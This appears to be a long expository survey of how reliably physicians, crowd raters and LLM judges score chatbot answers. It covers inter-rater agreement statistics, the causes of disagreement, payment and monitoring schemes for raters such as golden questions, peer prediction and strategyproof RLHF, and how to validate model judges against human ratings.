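*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports the reliability of five experts' average scores as 0.94 for diagnosis and 0.75 for instructions on taking the medicine. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single expert's reliability would be about 0.76 on diagnosis and 0.37 on the instructions. If a team accepted 0.75 and then hired one expert per answer, its scores on the instructions would reflect the rater more than the answer. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a single-rater reliability of between 0.49 and 0.55 on its three criteria and finds only the averaged ratings acceptable.

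### Why physicians disagree about the same answer

The HealthBench analysis by Borgohain and Mariathas is unusually large, with 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 34 criteria that many conversations share. A case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. Of the 29,511 cases, 94% had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Agreement on 77.5% of cases sounds respectable, but 77% of all verdicts were "met". An approximate calculation gives a chance agreement of 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65, and a kappa of

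(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

This calculation assumes that all physicians are equally lenient and that every case has two graders, so the second decimal place is unreliable. Even so, agreement between physicians using the same written criterion was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

To find out where the differences come from, Borgohain and Mariathas scored each verdict as 1 or 0 and modelled it as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for how lenient the physician is, an adjustment for how easy the criterion is to meet, and a residual. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. The residual, which is specific to the individual case, accounted for the other 81.8%.

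The low figure for physicians means that harsh and lenient graders are not the main cause of disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The leftover 81.8%, which Borgohain and Mariathas interpret as noise in the physicians' judgement, also includes differences between answers, since some meet a criterion and others don't. Their model has no term for the case itself, so it can't separate the two, but a rough calculation can. Pairs of yes-or-no verdicts on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, and the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is about 0.18, so a little over 60% of it is disagreement about the same case. Roughly 60 of the 81.8 points are therefore disagreement, and roughly 20 are differences between answers that the physicians would agree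 on.

Very little predicted which cases physicians would disagree on. The criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. No two medical specialties differed reliably. Criteria that called for a value judgement caused somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording and length measures together explained about 1% of the variation. Models that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance at predicting disagreement.

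The most useful result came from a subset of 8,526 cases. A separate group of physicians had already labelled each of these conversations by the kind of uncertainty it contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

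The odds of a split are the share of split cases divided by the share of agreed ones, so 28.0/72.0 = 0.39 for the last group and 13.2/86.8 = 0.15 for the first. Missing context more than doubled the odds, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Two doctors who know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed can easily agree that a good answer should mention that. But if a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child and doesn't mention the child's weight, one doctor might picture a toddler and fail an answer that gives a general range, while the other pictures a ten-year-old and passes it.

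These labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split, so they are nearly useless for predicting which cases physicians will split on. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even with better-designed conversations. That is probably right, but the 3.4% figure understates the possible gain. If adding the missing details brought the last group's split rate down to 13.2%, the number of split cases in the subset would fall by about 30%. This estimate is optimistic, because vague conversations may be harder to judge for other reasons too, and the study didn't test the effect by adding the details and having physicians grade the answers again.

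Adding details would also defeat the purpose of some HealthBench conversations, which test whether a chatbot asks for context when it needs it. For those, a better fix is a criterion that specifies what a good answer does without the missing fact, such as "Asks for the child's weight before giving a dose".

### Criteria that people agree on

Agreement is much higher when a criterion asks whether a specific thing is in the answer. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás et al., 2026) used written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. For a question about the role of ATP in muscle contraction, the criteria required the answer to say that ATP supplies energy, mention that the cross-bridges between muscle filaments detach, and name the proteins actin and myosin. Two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts on criteria like these, with a kappa of 0.82.

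Those two figures imply that about 80% of the verdicts were "met", close to the 77% in HealthBench, so the correction for chance doesn't account for the gap between 0.82 and 0.36. But the sample is small. The 200 verdicts came from five models' answers to 11 subquestions, and a reviewer who misread one criterion could have repeated the mistake five times.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots for behaviour that may make users emotionally dependent on them, such as flattery or claiming to have a childhood. Pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.76 on 90 replies and 0.73 on 180 new ones. The first figure combines three pairs, each of which judged 30 replies. Their kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, which shows how much a result from a few dozen items depends on who is rating.

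The second round had 20 replies for each type of behaviour. Some of those results are below, next to figures from *MATRI* (2026), in which experts scored a chatbot's answers about maternal health:

| What people judged | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot invents personal details | 0.90 | Huang and colleagues |
| Chatbot uses "we" as if it were human | 0.90 | Huang and colleagues |
| Chatbot tries to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | Huang and colleagues |
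| Chatbot gives in to the user too readily | 0.57 | Huang and colleagues |
| Chatbot imitates human speech habits | 0.47 | Huang and colleagues |
| Health answer is correct | 0.45 | *MATRI* |
| Health answer suits local conditions | 0.37 | *MATRI* |
| Health answer communicates well | 0.14 | *MATRI* |

With 20 replies, one changed verdict moves raw agreement by five points, so the order of the first five rows could easily change. The MATRI figures use a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, agreement on communication quality was very low, and slightly worse than chance for some pairs of experts.

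How concrete a criterion sounds doesn't reliably predict how well people will agree on it. In *Autorubric* (2026), a second round of labelling on 50 chatbot conversations matched the original labels best on naturalness (kappa 0.87) and worst on response length (0.51). Length is easy to count, but the criterion asked whether the reply was "just right" or "too brief", and people put that boundary in different places. A 200-word limit would have brought agreement close to 100%, but it would have failed some good answers.

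Written guidance can make a large difference. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
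| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the definition with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who received the short definition disagreed about as much as those who gave their personal opinion, and they disagreed about the same posts. Each person saw only one version of the instructions, so the experiment can't show how much any individual's verdicts would change with different instructions. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the third group was more like-minded to begin with.

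Detailed guidance doesn't always work this well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), annotators scored Korean replies from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a rubric and a model answer worth full marks. Two annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, and their scores differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. They agreed most often on the lowest score and least often on the highest. A five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question, and people seem to recognise a bad answer more easily than they can judge how good a decent one is.

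High agreement on a criterion isn't evidence that the criterion matters. Raters would agree almost perfectly on whether a tour mentions Lisbon, and less well on whether two elderly people would enjoy it. Deleting the second criterion would raise the rubric's kappa but make the rubric worse. Similarly, the 0.78 in the hate-speech experiment shows that people can apply someone else's definition consistently, but not whether the definition is good.

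### Asking the same person twice

When two people disagree, one may have made a mistake, or each may hold a settled view. Having people grade the same case twice helps distinguish these explanations, but no physician did so in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. For one borderline category, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

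Ordinary preferences between chatbot answers aren't very stable either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Chance would give less than 50%, since people could also call the answers about the same, so even the slight preferences probably carry some information. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

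Individual annotators were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again with the order reversed, they gave the same rating for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24 cases and were never off by more than one point. Different annotators were more than one point apart in 18.5% of comparisons, and alpha between them was only 0.33. The evidence is thin, with 24 repeats, but it suggests that each person had a fairly stable idea of what "similar in meaning" meant and that these ideas differed from person to person.

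A person can also be more consistent on one part of a task than on another. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The changes were systematic, since the later reading followed much the same sequence of functions but started them one step earlier or later. A simple count of matching labels would show a large disagreement, even though the two readings describe nearly the same story.

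Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't express a preference. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In PRISM, an existing collection of chatbot ratings, they found 44 cases in which one person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to the rater having no real opinion. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the chatbot says hello and offers to help.

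They classed another 14 as preferences that people formed on the spot. For example, one person gave the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real view that hadn't settled yet. These proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless.

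Ghafouri and colleagues also found that wording alone can shift a rating. In PluriHarms, a collection of judgements about harmful requests, one person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness, and a more technical version of much the same request 0. For pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

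### What to do about a disagreement

When two raters disagree, it helps to have each of them rate the same answer again a few days later. If one changes their verdict, the original disagreement was at least partly error, caused by carelessness or the lack of a firm opinion. If neither does, the next step is to ask both raters for their reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeat ratings can't detect a difference in interpretation. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both can apply their own meaning consistently.

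If the raters read the criterion differently, as with the tram ride, the rubric's author should clarify it, for example as "Includes a seated break of at least ten minutes every hour, not counting time on transport". Röttger and colleagues treat every disagreement under a shared standard as a problem to act on, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. A clearer criterion won't prevent all random slips, but averaging several raters' scores reduces their effect, as the formula for the intraclass correlation shows.

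Dropping inconsistent raters is risky because it can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half had given harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. The scale may explain part of this difference, since someone who gives 100 to nearly everything has little opportunity to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency could therefore select the strictest raters instead of the most careful ones.

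Sometimes raters understand the criterion the same way but imagine different facts. One thinks the Lisbon parents are fit 65-year-olds, and the other thinks they are 85 and use walking sticks. Someone has to ask the user, or at least give all the raters the same description of the parents, because more raters and stricter definitions won't help. The HealthBench result suggests that such differences in assumed facts are a common and fixable source of disagreement.

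The remaining disagreements are legitimate differences of view. Two raters may know that the parents are 70 and healthy, agree on what "a relaxed pace" means, and still disagree about whether three museums in a day is too many. Such differences often follow a pattern. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kappa between them ranged from only 0.31 to 0.41, but each had lasting habits. One, for example, chose "neutral" more often than the others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical method for separating disagreement caused by difficult items from disagreement caused by lasting differences between raters. In its case study, the lasting differences contributed substantially.

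Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench, but that figure measures overall strictness, so it conflicts with this less than it seems to. A physician can be strict about safety warnings and relaxed about tone while being average overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, that variation accounted for about half of the 15.8% of the variance they had attributed to the criteria. Physicians' personal readings of particular criteria therefore seem to matter more than their overall strictness, though both are small compared with the disagreement over individual cases.

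When raters have legitimate differences, averaging their scores can produce a standard that none of them holds. If five raters give the tour's pace a 1 and five give it a 5, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had found it mediocre. Developers who keep the individual ratings can report the whole distribution, train a model to predict it, or predict each rater's scores separately. A system called LLM-Rubric takes the last approach and learns how each rater combines judgements on separate criteria into a score.

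Whether to keep the spread of ratings depends on what the ratings are for. Röttger and colleagues contrast a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful with a social media company that has to apply one content policy to everyone. The researcher should ask for personal opinions and keep them all. The company should choose a standard, write it down in detail and train people to apply it, so that those who object can at least see what it is. Vague instructions combined with a majority vote produce a dataset that records neither the range of opinion nor a clear rule.

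Surveying opinion properly is expensive because capturing a representative spread of views on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts. A rubric for a single user's request rarely needs so many raters. The view that counts is that of the person who asked for the tour, who can say how many museums the parents would enjoy.

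## Monitoring and paying raters

Companies train models mostly on judgements from paid raters rather than from the users who made the requests. Raters sometimes disagree because of carelessness, and how careful they are depends partly on how the company checks and pays them.

### What the company cannot see

Raters need minutes to read two long answers properly but only a second to click on one at random. If the task has no correct answer, a careless choice looks just like an unusual preference. Researchers can't identify careless raters from the finished model either, because it is trained on many people's combined labels.

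Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the company, wants careful work, but the agent, here the rater, bears the cost of taking care. The company sees only the labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write the two sides' interests as

rater's benefit = G(w) − E(η)

company's benefit = μ(η) − w

where w is the pay and η (the Greek letter eta) is the share of labels that the rater gives carefully. E is the cost of effort, G is what the money is worth to the rater, and μ is what careful labels are worth to the company. The company announces a pay rule, and the rater then chooses the η that suits them best, or turns the job down.

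In this model, a careful rater picks between two answers with the same probabilities as the population, and a careless one picks at random. Suppose 90% of people prefer tour A. A rater who is careful on 80% of pairs picks A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one who is always careful. If the population is evenly split, both probabilities are 0.50, so we can't tell anything about the rater's care from the label.

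### Checking against an expert, or against the same rater

The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. Under the model,

chance of agreement = (1 + cη) / 2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

Here p is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and q is the probability that the expert does. Each check gives more information about how careful the rater was when c is larger.

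Liu, Wang and colleagues propose slipping some pairs into a rater's work twice and counting how often the rater makes the same choice both times. The formula is the same, with 1 − δ in place of c, where δ is the share of pairs on which even a careful rater guesses.

The table shows roughly how many checks it takes to tell a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. These figures are worked examples based on the two formulas, with δ set to 0.1:

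| Check | c | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 90% of people prefer the same answer | 0.64 | 82.0% | 75.6% | 440 |
| Expert, 70% of people prefer the same answer | 0.16 | 58.0% | 56.4% | 10,300 |
| Same, but the expert always picks the popular answer | 0.40 | 70.0% | 66.0% | 1,500 |
| Repeated pairs | 0.90 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 110 |

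When tastes differ, even careful raters often disagree with the expert, so careful and careless raters get similar results when checked against the expert's choices. Showing raters the same pair twice avoids this problem because each rater's answer is compared only with their own earlier one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison using real preference data. They calculated the error of the best possible expert check, which assumes exact knowledge of how popular each answer is. On three of four datasets, it needed 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them, so the company might as well have the expert do the labelling instead. On the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, far fewer checks were enough.

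Repeated pairs have an advantage only if δ is small. Liu, Wang and colleagues set it to 0.02 in their main simulation of payments, which looks optimistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If all of them were careful, δ would be about 0.64 and the check would need about 1,900 repeats, making it worse than checking raters against an expert on clear cases. This comparison is rough because those people could also call two answers equal. Repeating a pair within the hour would raise agreement, but partly because raters would remember their first choice.

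A rater can also be consistent and wrong. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either will pass every check that repeats a comparison, and so will a conscientious rater who has misunderstood the instructions. Inconsistency isn't always a sign of low effort, either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits explained little of it. Docking pay for inconsistency would sometimes punish raters for having no opinion about an output, such as a chatbot's greeting.

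### Pay per match, or a single bonus

Suppose the company wants a rater to be careful on 80% of a batch that includes 100 repeated pairs. The rater could earn $100 elsewhere in the same time, and their effort costs them the equivalent of 22.5η² dollars, or $14.40 when η is 0.8. With δ at 0.1, 86% of the repeats should then match. Here are two contracts that would work for a rater who cares only about average pay:

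| | Linear contract | Binary contract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $45.60 | $94.03 |
| Extra pay | $0.80 per matching repeat | $21.71 if at least 81 repeats match |
| Average pay | $114.40 | $114.40 |
| Standard deviation of pay | $2.78 | $5.21 |

Under the linear contract, each extra unit of care η raises expected pay by 80 × 0.45 = $36. The cost of effort rises at a rate of 45η, which is also $36 per unit when η is 0.8, so the rater has no reason to take more or less care. The binary contract gives the same incentive at that point, but a rater who takes exactly the desired care still misses the bonus about 6% of the time by chance.

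Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to offer something extra to make up for the risk. It would not have to if it could observe η directly and pay for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove how fast the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows:

linear contract: shortfall proportional to 1 / (I × n)

binary contract: shortfall proportional to 1 / √(I × n × log n)

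Here, I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about η. For these checks, it equals c² / (1 − c²η²). Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the shortfall to 25% of its original size under the linear contract, but only to about 42% under the binary one. There is also a proof that no contract of any form can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

The quality of the check matters at least as much. At η = 0.8, I is 1.68 for the repeated pairs in the earlier table and 0.026 for the ordinary expert when 70% of people prefer the same answer. With a linear contract, the company would need about 65 times as many expert checks as repeated pairs to do equally well. With only 100 expert checks, the contract would have to pay $4.50 per agreement to give the same incentive, and the base pay would be −$139.40, so raters would have to pay to start work, which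 few would do.

Binary contracts do worse because raters adjust their effort to the bar. With more checks, a rater well above the bar is almost certain to pass, so they can save effort by slackening until they are only just above it, where passing again depends partly on luck. If raters could choose only among a few fixed levels of care, they couldn't slacken slightly, and the shortfall would shrink exponentially with the number of checks.

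Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a bar does have the advantage of setting a clear standard, while linear pay gives the company less control over how carefully raters work. Both contracts require the company to know what effort costs the rater, which in practice it would have to guess.

### Hidden questions with known answers

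Golden questions are tasks with known answers, hidden among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a good one has a clear answer and looks like the rest of the work. They tested this with 90 workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each worker chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs of chatbot answers. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

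For 45 of the workers, the checks were ordinary pairs on which a reward model was at least 99.99% sure of the answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select. The results are each group's accuracy on the seven remaining pairs:

| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real golden question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
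| Visible instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Workers who passed the checks did better on the other pairs, so the checks help find good raters. The real golden questions separated the groups more clearly, but with 45 people per version, the four-point difference could easily be chance. Every worker could earn a bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. The experiment also used only two golden questions per person, while Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred.

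Unpaid users need a different approach. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving less weight to users who often prefer the worse one. Every comparison then serves as a weak golden question, but the method also penalises users who have good reasons to prefer the weaker model's answer.

Golden questions can stop working when raters have AI help. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study raters who can either check a model's suggested answer or accept it unchecked. If the suggestions are right 99% of the time, perfect checking raises accuracy by only one percentage point. If checking takes 10 cents' worth of effort per task, the reward for a correct answer has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile.

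Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy has this problem, including pay for golden questions or for agreement with other raters. As the model's error rate approaches zero, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit.

Their remedy is to plant wrong suggestions and pay a bonus for each one the rater corrects. If 5% of suggestions are planted errors, a $2 bonus makes checking worth an average of 10 cents per task, however accurate the model is otherwise. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real mistakes, or raters will learn to look only for the planted ones.

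### Paying for honest reports without an answer key

Companies could also pay raters for agreeing with one another, but this can reward lying. Suppose raters who find the Lisbon tour relaxing expect 90% of other raters to say the same, while those who find it tiring still expect 60% to say "relaxing". If they were paid for agreeing, all of them would say "relaxing".

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced peer prediction, which treats each report as a forecast of another rater's report. Saying "relaxing" counts as a 90% forecast that the other rater will say "relaxing", and saying "tiring" counts as a 60% forecast. The score can be the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other rater said. For a rater who found the tour tiring, the expected scores are

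honest report: 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67

false report: 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.98

Adding a constant makes the payments positive, and scaling them up makes careful work worth the effort. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, so no rater gains by lying if the others are honest.

This version of the method requires the company to know the 90% and 60% figures in advance. It also has equilibria other than honesty. If everyone says "relaxing" without reading the tour, each rater scores ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, while honest raters average about −0.37, so raters can earn more by coordinating than by rating honestly.

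The Bayesian truth serum avoids the need for those figures by asking raters for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. In Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), raters score higher for answers that are more common than the raters collectively predicted. If 30% say "tiring" and the typical prediction was 20%, each rater who gave that answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. Those who said "relaxing", at 70% against a predicted 80%, score −0.13. Accurate predictions also raise a rater's score.

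Someone who found the tour tiring will take that as evidence that others did too, so they will expect other people to underestimate how common "tiring" is. This makes the honest answer look like the best choice, even to someone who knows they are in a minority. The argument assumes that raters share an understanding of how tastes are distributed, as *Collective Revelation* explains, and that they draw the right conclusions from their own taste. It also requires many raters per item. With two raters, as in most HealthBench cases, the share giving a particular answer can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

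The method has had some success with people. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, respondents said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the made-up ones, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. But whether someone recognises a name is a matter of fact, and answering takes much less effort than comparing two long answers.

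Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment rule for comparisons. Suppose a rater says tour A is better than tour B. If that is right, a third tour, C, is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The rater therefore gains if a second rater prefers C to B and loses if a third rater prefers C to A. If all raters always pick the first tour they see, the gain and the loss cancel out, so they earn nothing by coordinating this way. Honest reporting earns at least as much as any other strategy that all raters could use without one of them gaining by switching.

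The proof assumes that raters see noisy versions of one underlying ranking. That is reasonable if some tours are better planned than others, but less so if half the raters love museums and the other half hate them. Existing data about sushi and music preferences don't fully satisfy the assumption, but tests on those data still favoured honest reports. The tests calculated what people would have earned and didn't pay anyone.

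*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies similar scoring to language models, rewarding one model's answer for how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer.

### Raters who want to steer the model

The discussion so far has assumed that raters want money and easy work, but some may also care what the model learns. A rater with strong political views might label carefully and consistently, pass every golden question, and still misreport their preferences to push the model toward those views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters can have this incentive once they understand how the company combines their labels.

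Averaging gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five raters think the ideal number of stops on a tour is 2, 3, 4, 4 and 7. The average is 4. If the last rater claims to want 22, the average becomes 7, which is what they wanted. The median is 4 in both cases.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when raters try this with preference pairs. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. For one of them, they construct a case where a single rater ruins the policy for everyone by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

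Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, the policy from any strategyproof method can in the worst case give them at most 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best policy would. With ten raters, that is a tenth, and collecting more labels doesn't raise that limit.

The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either obey one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. Obeying one rater can leave the other nine with nothing they want, and the two fixed options may both be bad. But this is a worst case. If the ten raters want much the same thing, obeying any one of them will mostly satisfy the rest, so the trade-off matters most on questions where raters disagree.

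*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies a fairer variant, random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and follows their preferences. Raters have no reason to lie, because a rater's report matters only if that rater is picked.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose giving up a little of each goal. Their method estimates each rater's reward function separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a cautious estimate. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as labels per rater increase, and the policy approaches the best one as both raters and labels increase.

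These guarantees hold only if each rater provides enough varied data and the policy can produce any combination of features. The second condition may often fail. For example, a tour can't include eight museums and a long rest after each. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) likewise only limits how much a rater can gain by misreporting, because full strategyproofness is too restrictive for the usual methods.

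### From pairs to criterion verdicts

The worked contracts, the golden-questions experiment, the payment scheme by Chen, Feng and Yu, and the strategyproofness results all concern choices between two answers. Rubric raters instead decide whether an answer meets a criterion, so several assumptions need to be rechecked.

The most important assumption is that careless raters choose at random. This is roughly true of someone who clicks without reading when pairs are shown in random order. But 77% of the HealthBench verdicts were "met", so a lazy rater could tick "met" every time and still agree with most of them. That rater would also match their own earlier verdicts on 100% of repeats, compared with 95% for the careful rater in the earlier example, so a bonus for consistency would favor the lazy one. A better check would be to show raters the tour again with its opening hours deleted and see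 whether their verdict on the opening-hours criterion changes.

The contract results also assume that checks are independent. A rater who skims one tour may get all four of its verdicts wrong, so 100 checked verdicts on 25 tours reveal less about the rater's care than 100 on separate tours. The company should spread its checks over many tours.

Expert checks become more attractive when criteria are concrete. The two reviewers in *BLUEX v2* agreed on 94.5% of verdicts. If careless raters guessed at random, that would correspond to a c of about 0.89, nearly as high as for the repeated pairs in the earlier table. An expert can also catch a rater who is consistently wrong. Repeated items are still better for criteria such as "has a relaxed pace", on which careful people differ.

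Peer prediction could work for a criterion that applies to many answers, because the company can learn how often raters agree on it. A criterion written for a single request has no record of past agreement. The payment method for comparisons doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on ranking three items against one another.

Strategic raters can exaggerate less when their only choices are "met" and "not met". If a rater cares only about getting the verdict on one criterion right, a majority vote gives them no reason to lie. But a rater who wants Answer B to win can still falsely mark Answer A's rest stops as missing. Whoever sets the criteria's weights also has more influence than any rater.

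## Checking a model judge against people

Models do most rubric scoring because they are fast and cheap. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) collected 129,770 judgements from five language models in 24 hours for $237. At a minute each, a person would need about 2,160 hours to make that many, more than a year of full-time work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested an even cheaper judge, a "decision model" that picks from a fixed set of answers and writes no text. It gave about 5,000 verdicts in 29 seconds for six cents.

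Before relying on a model judge, a team can check whether its verdicts stay the same when repeated, agree with those of other model judges, and agree with people's. Only the comparison with people measures validity, which is how well the scores track the quality they are supposed to measure. Teams may be tempted to skip it because the other two checks need no human labels.

### Agreeing with itself

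In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models each scored 300 chatbot answers three times from 0 to 100, using the same rubric. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from people's score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
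| Average amount above people's score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama gave the same score more often when it repeated a judgment, but its scores were further from people's. On mathematics questions, its scores were consistent but almost unrelated to people's, with a correlation of 0.03.

Both judges are small and dated, so we can't infer from these correlations how well a current model would do. Pairs of human annotators also correlated at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high for a 100-point scale. The main point holds regardless, because a judge can be consistently wrong, just as a human rater can.

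How consistent a model judge's scores are between runs also depends on its settings. Han and Kim ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Its scores for news summaries differed between runs 2% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-6 Luna, but that alone doesn't make Haiku the better judge.

Repeat runs are more useful for measuring noise. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japan, for example by replacing a foreign emergency number with 119. The judge's verdicts on changed criteria differed from its verdicts under a plain translation 17.7% of the time. Regrading alone changed 7.3% of verdicts, so the new wording probably accounts for only about ten of the 17.7 percentage points.

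### Agreeing with other judges

Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges on seven datasets where people had rated text on graded scales. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For one set of chatbot replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. On the errors the decision model was most confident about, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, while about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. A second judge is therefore unlikely to catch the first one's confident mistakes.

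Judges can agree with one another more than with people simply because human labels are noisy. On four of the six datasets with several raters per item, the judges matched the human label at least as well as a single rater matched the average of the others. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because the label they are compared with averages one more person's rating and so has less random error.

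Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, show how much this can matter. They used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five judges. On one quality, the correlation between a judge and a single person was 0.418. Against the average of all three people it was 0.519, which looks better than the 0.474 between two people. Here are the fair comparisons, with one rater or judge on each side:

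| Quality rated | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

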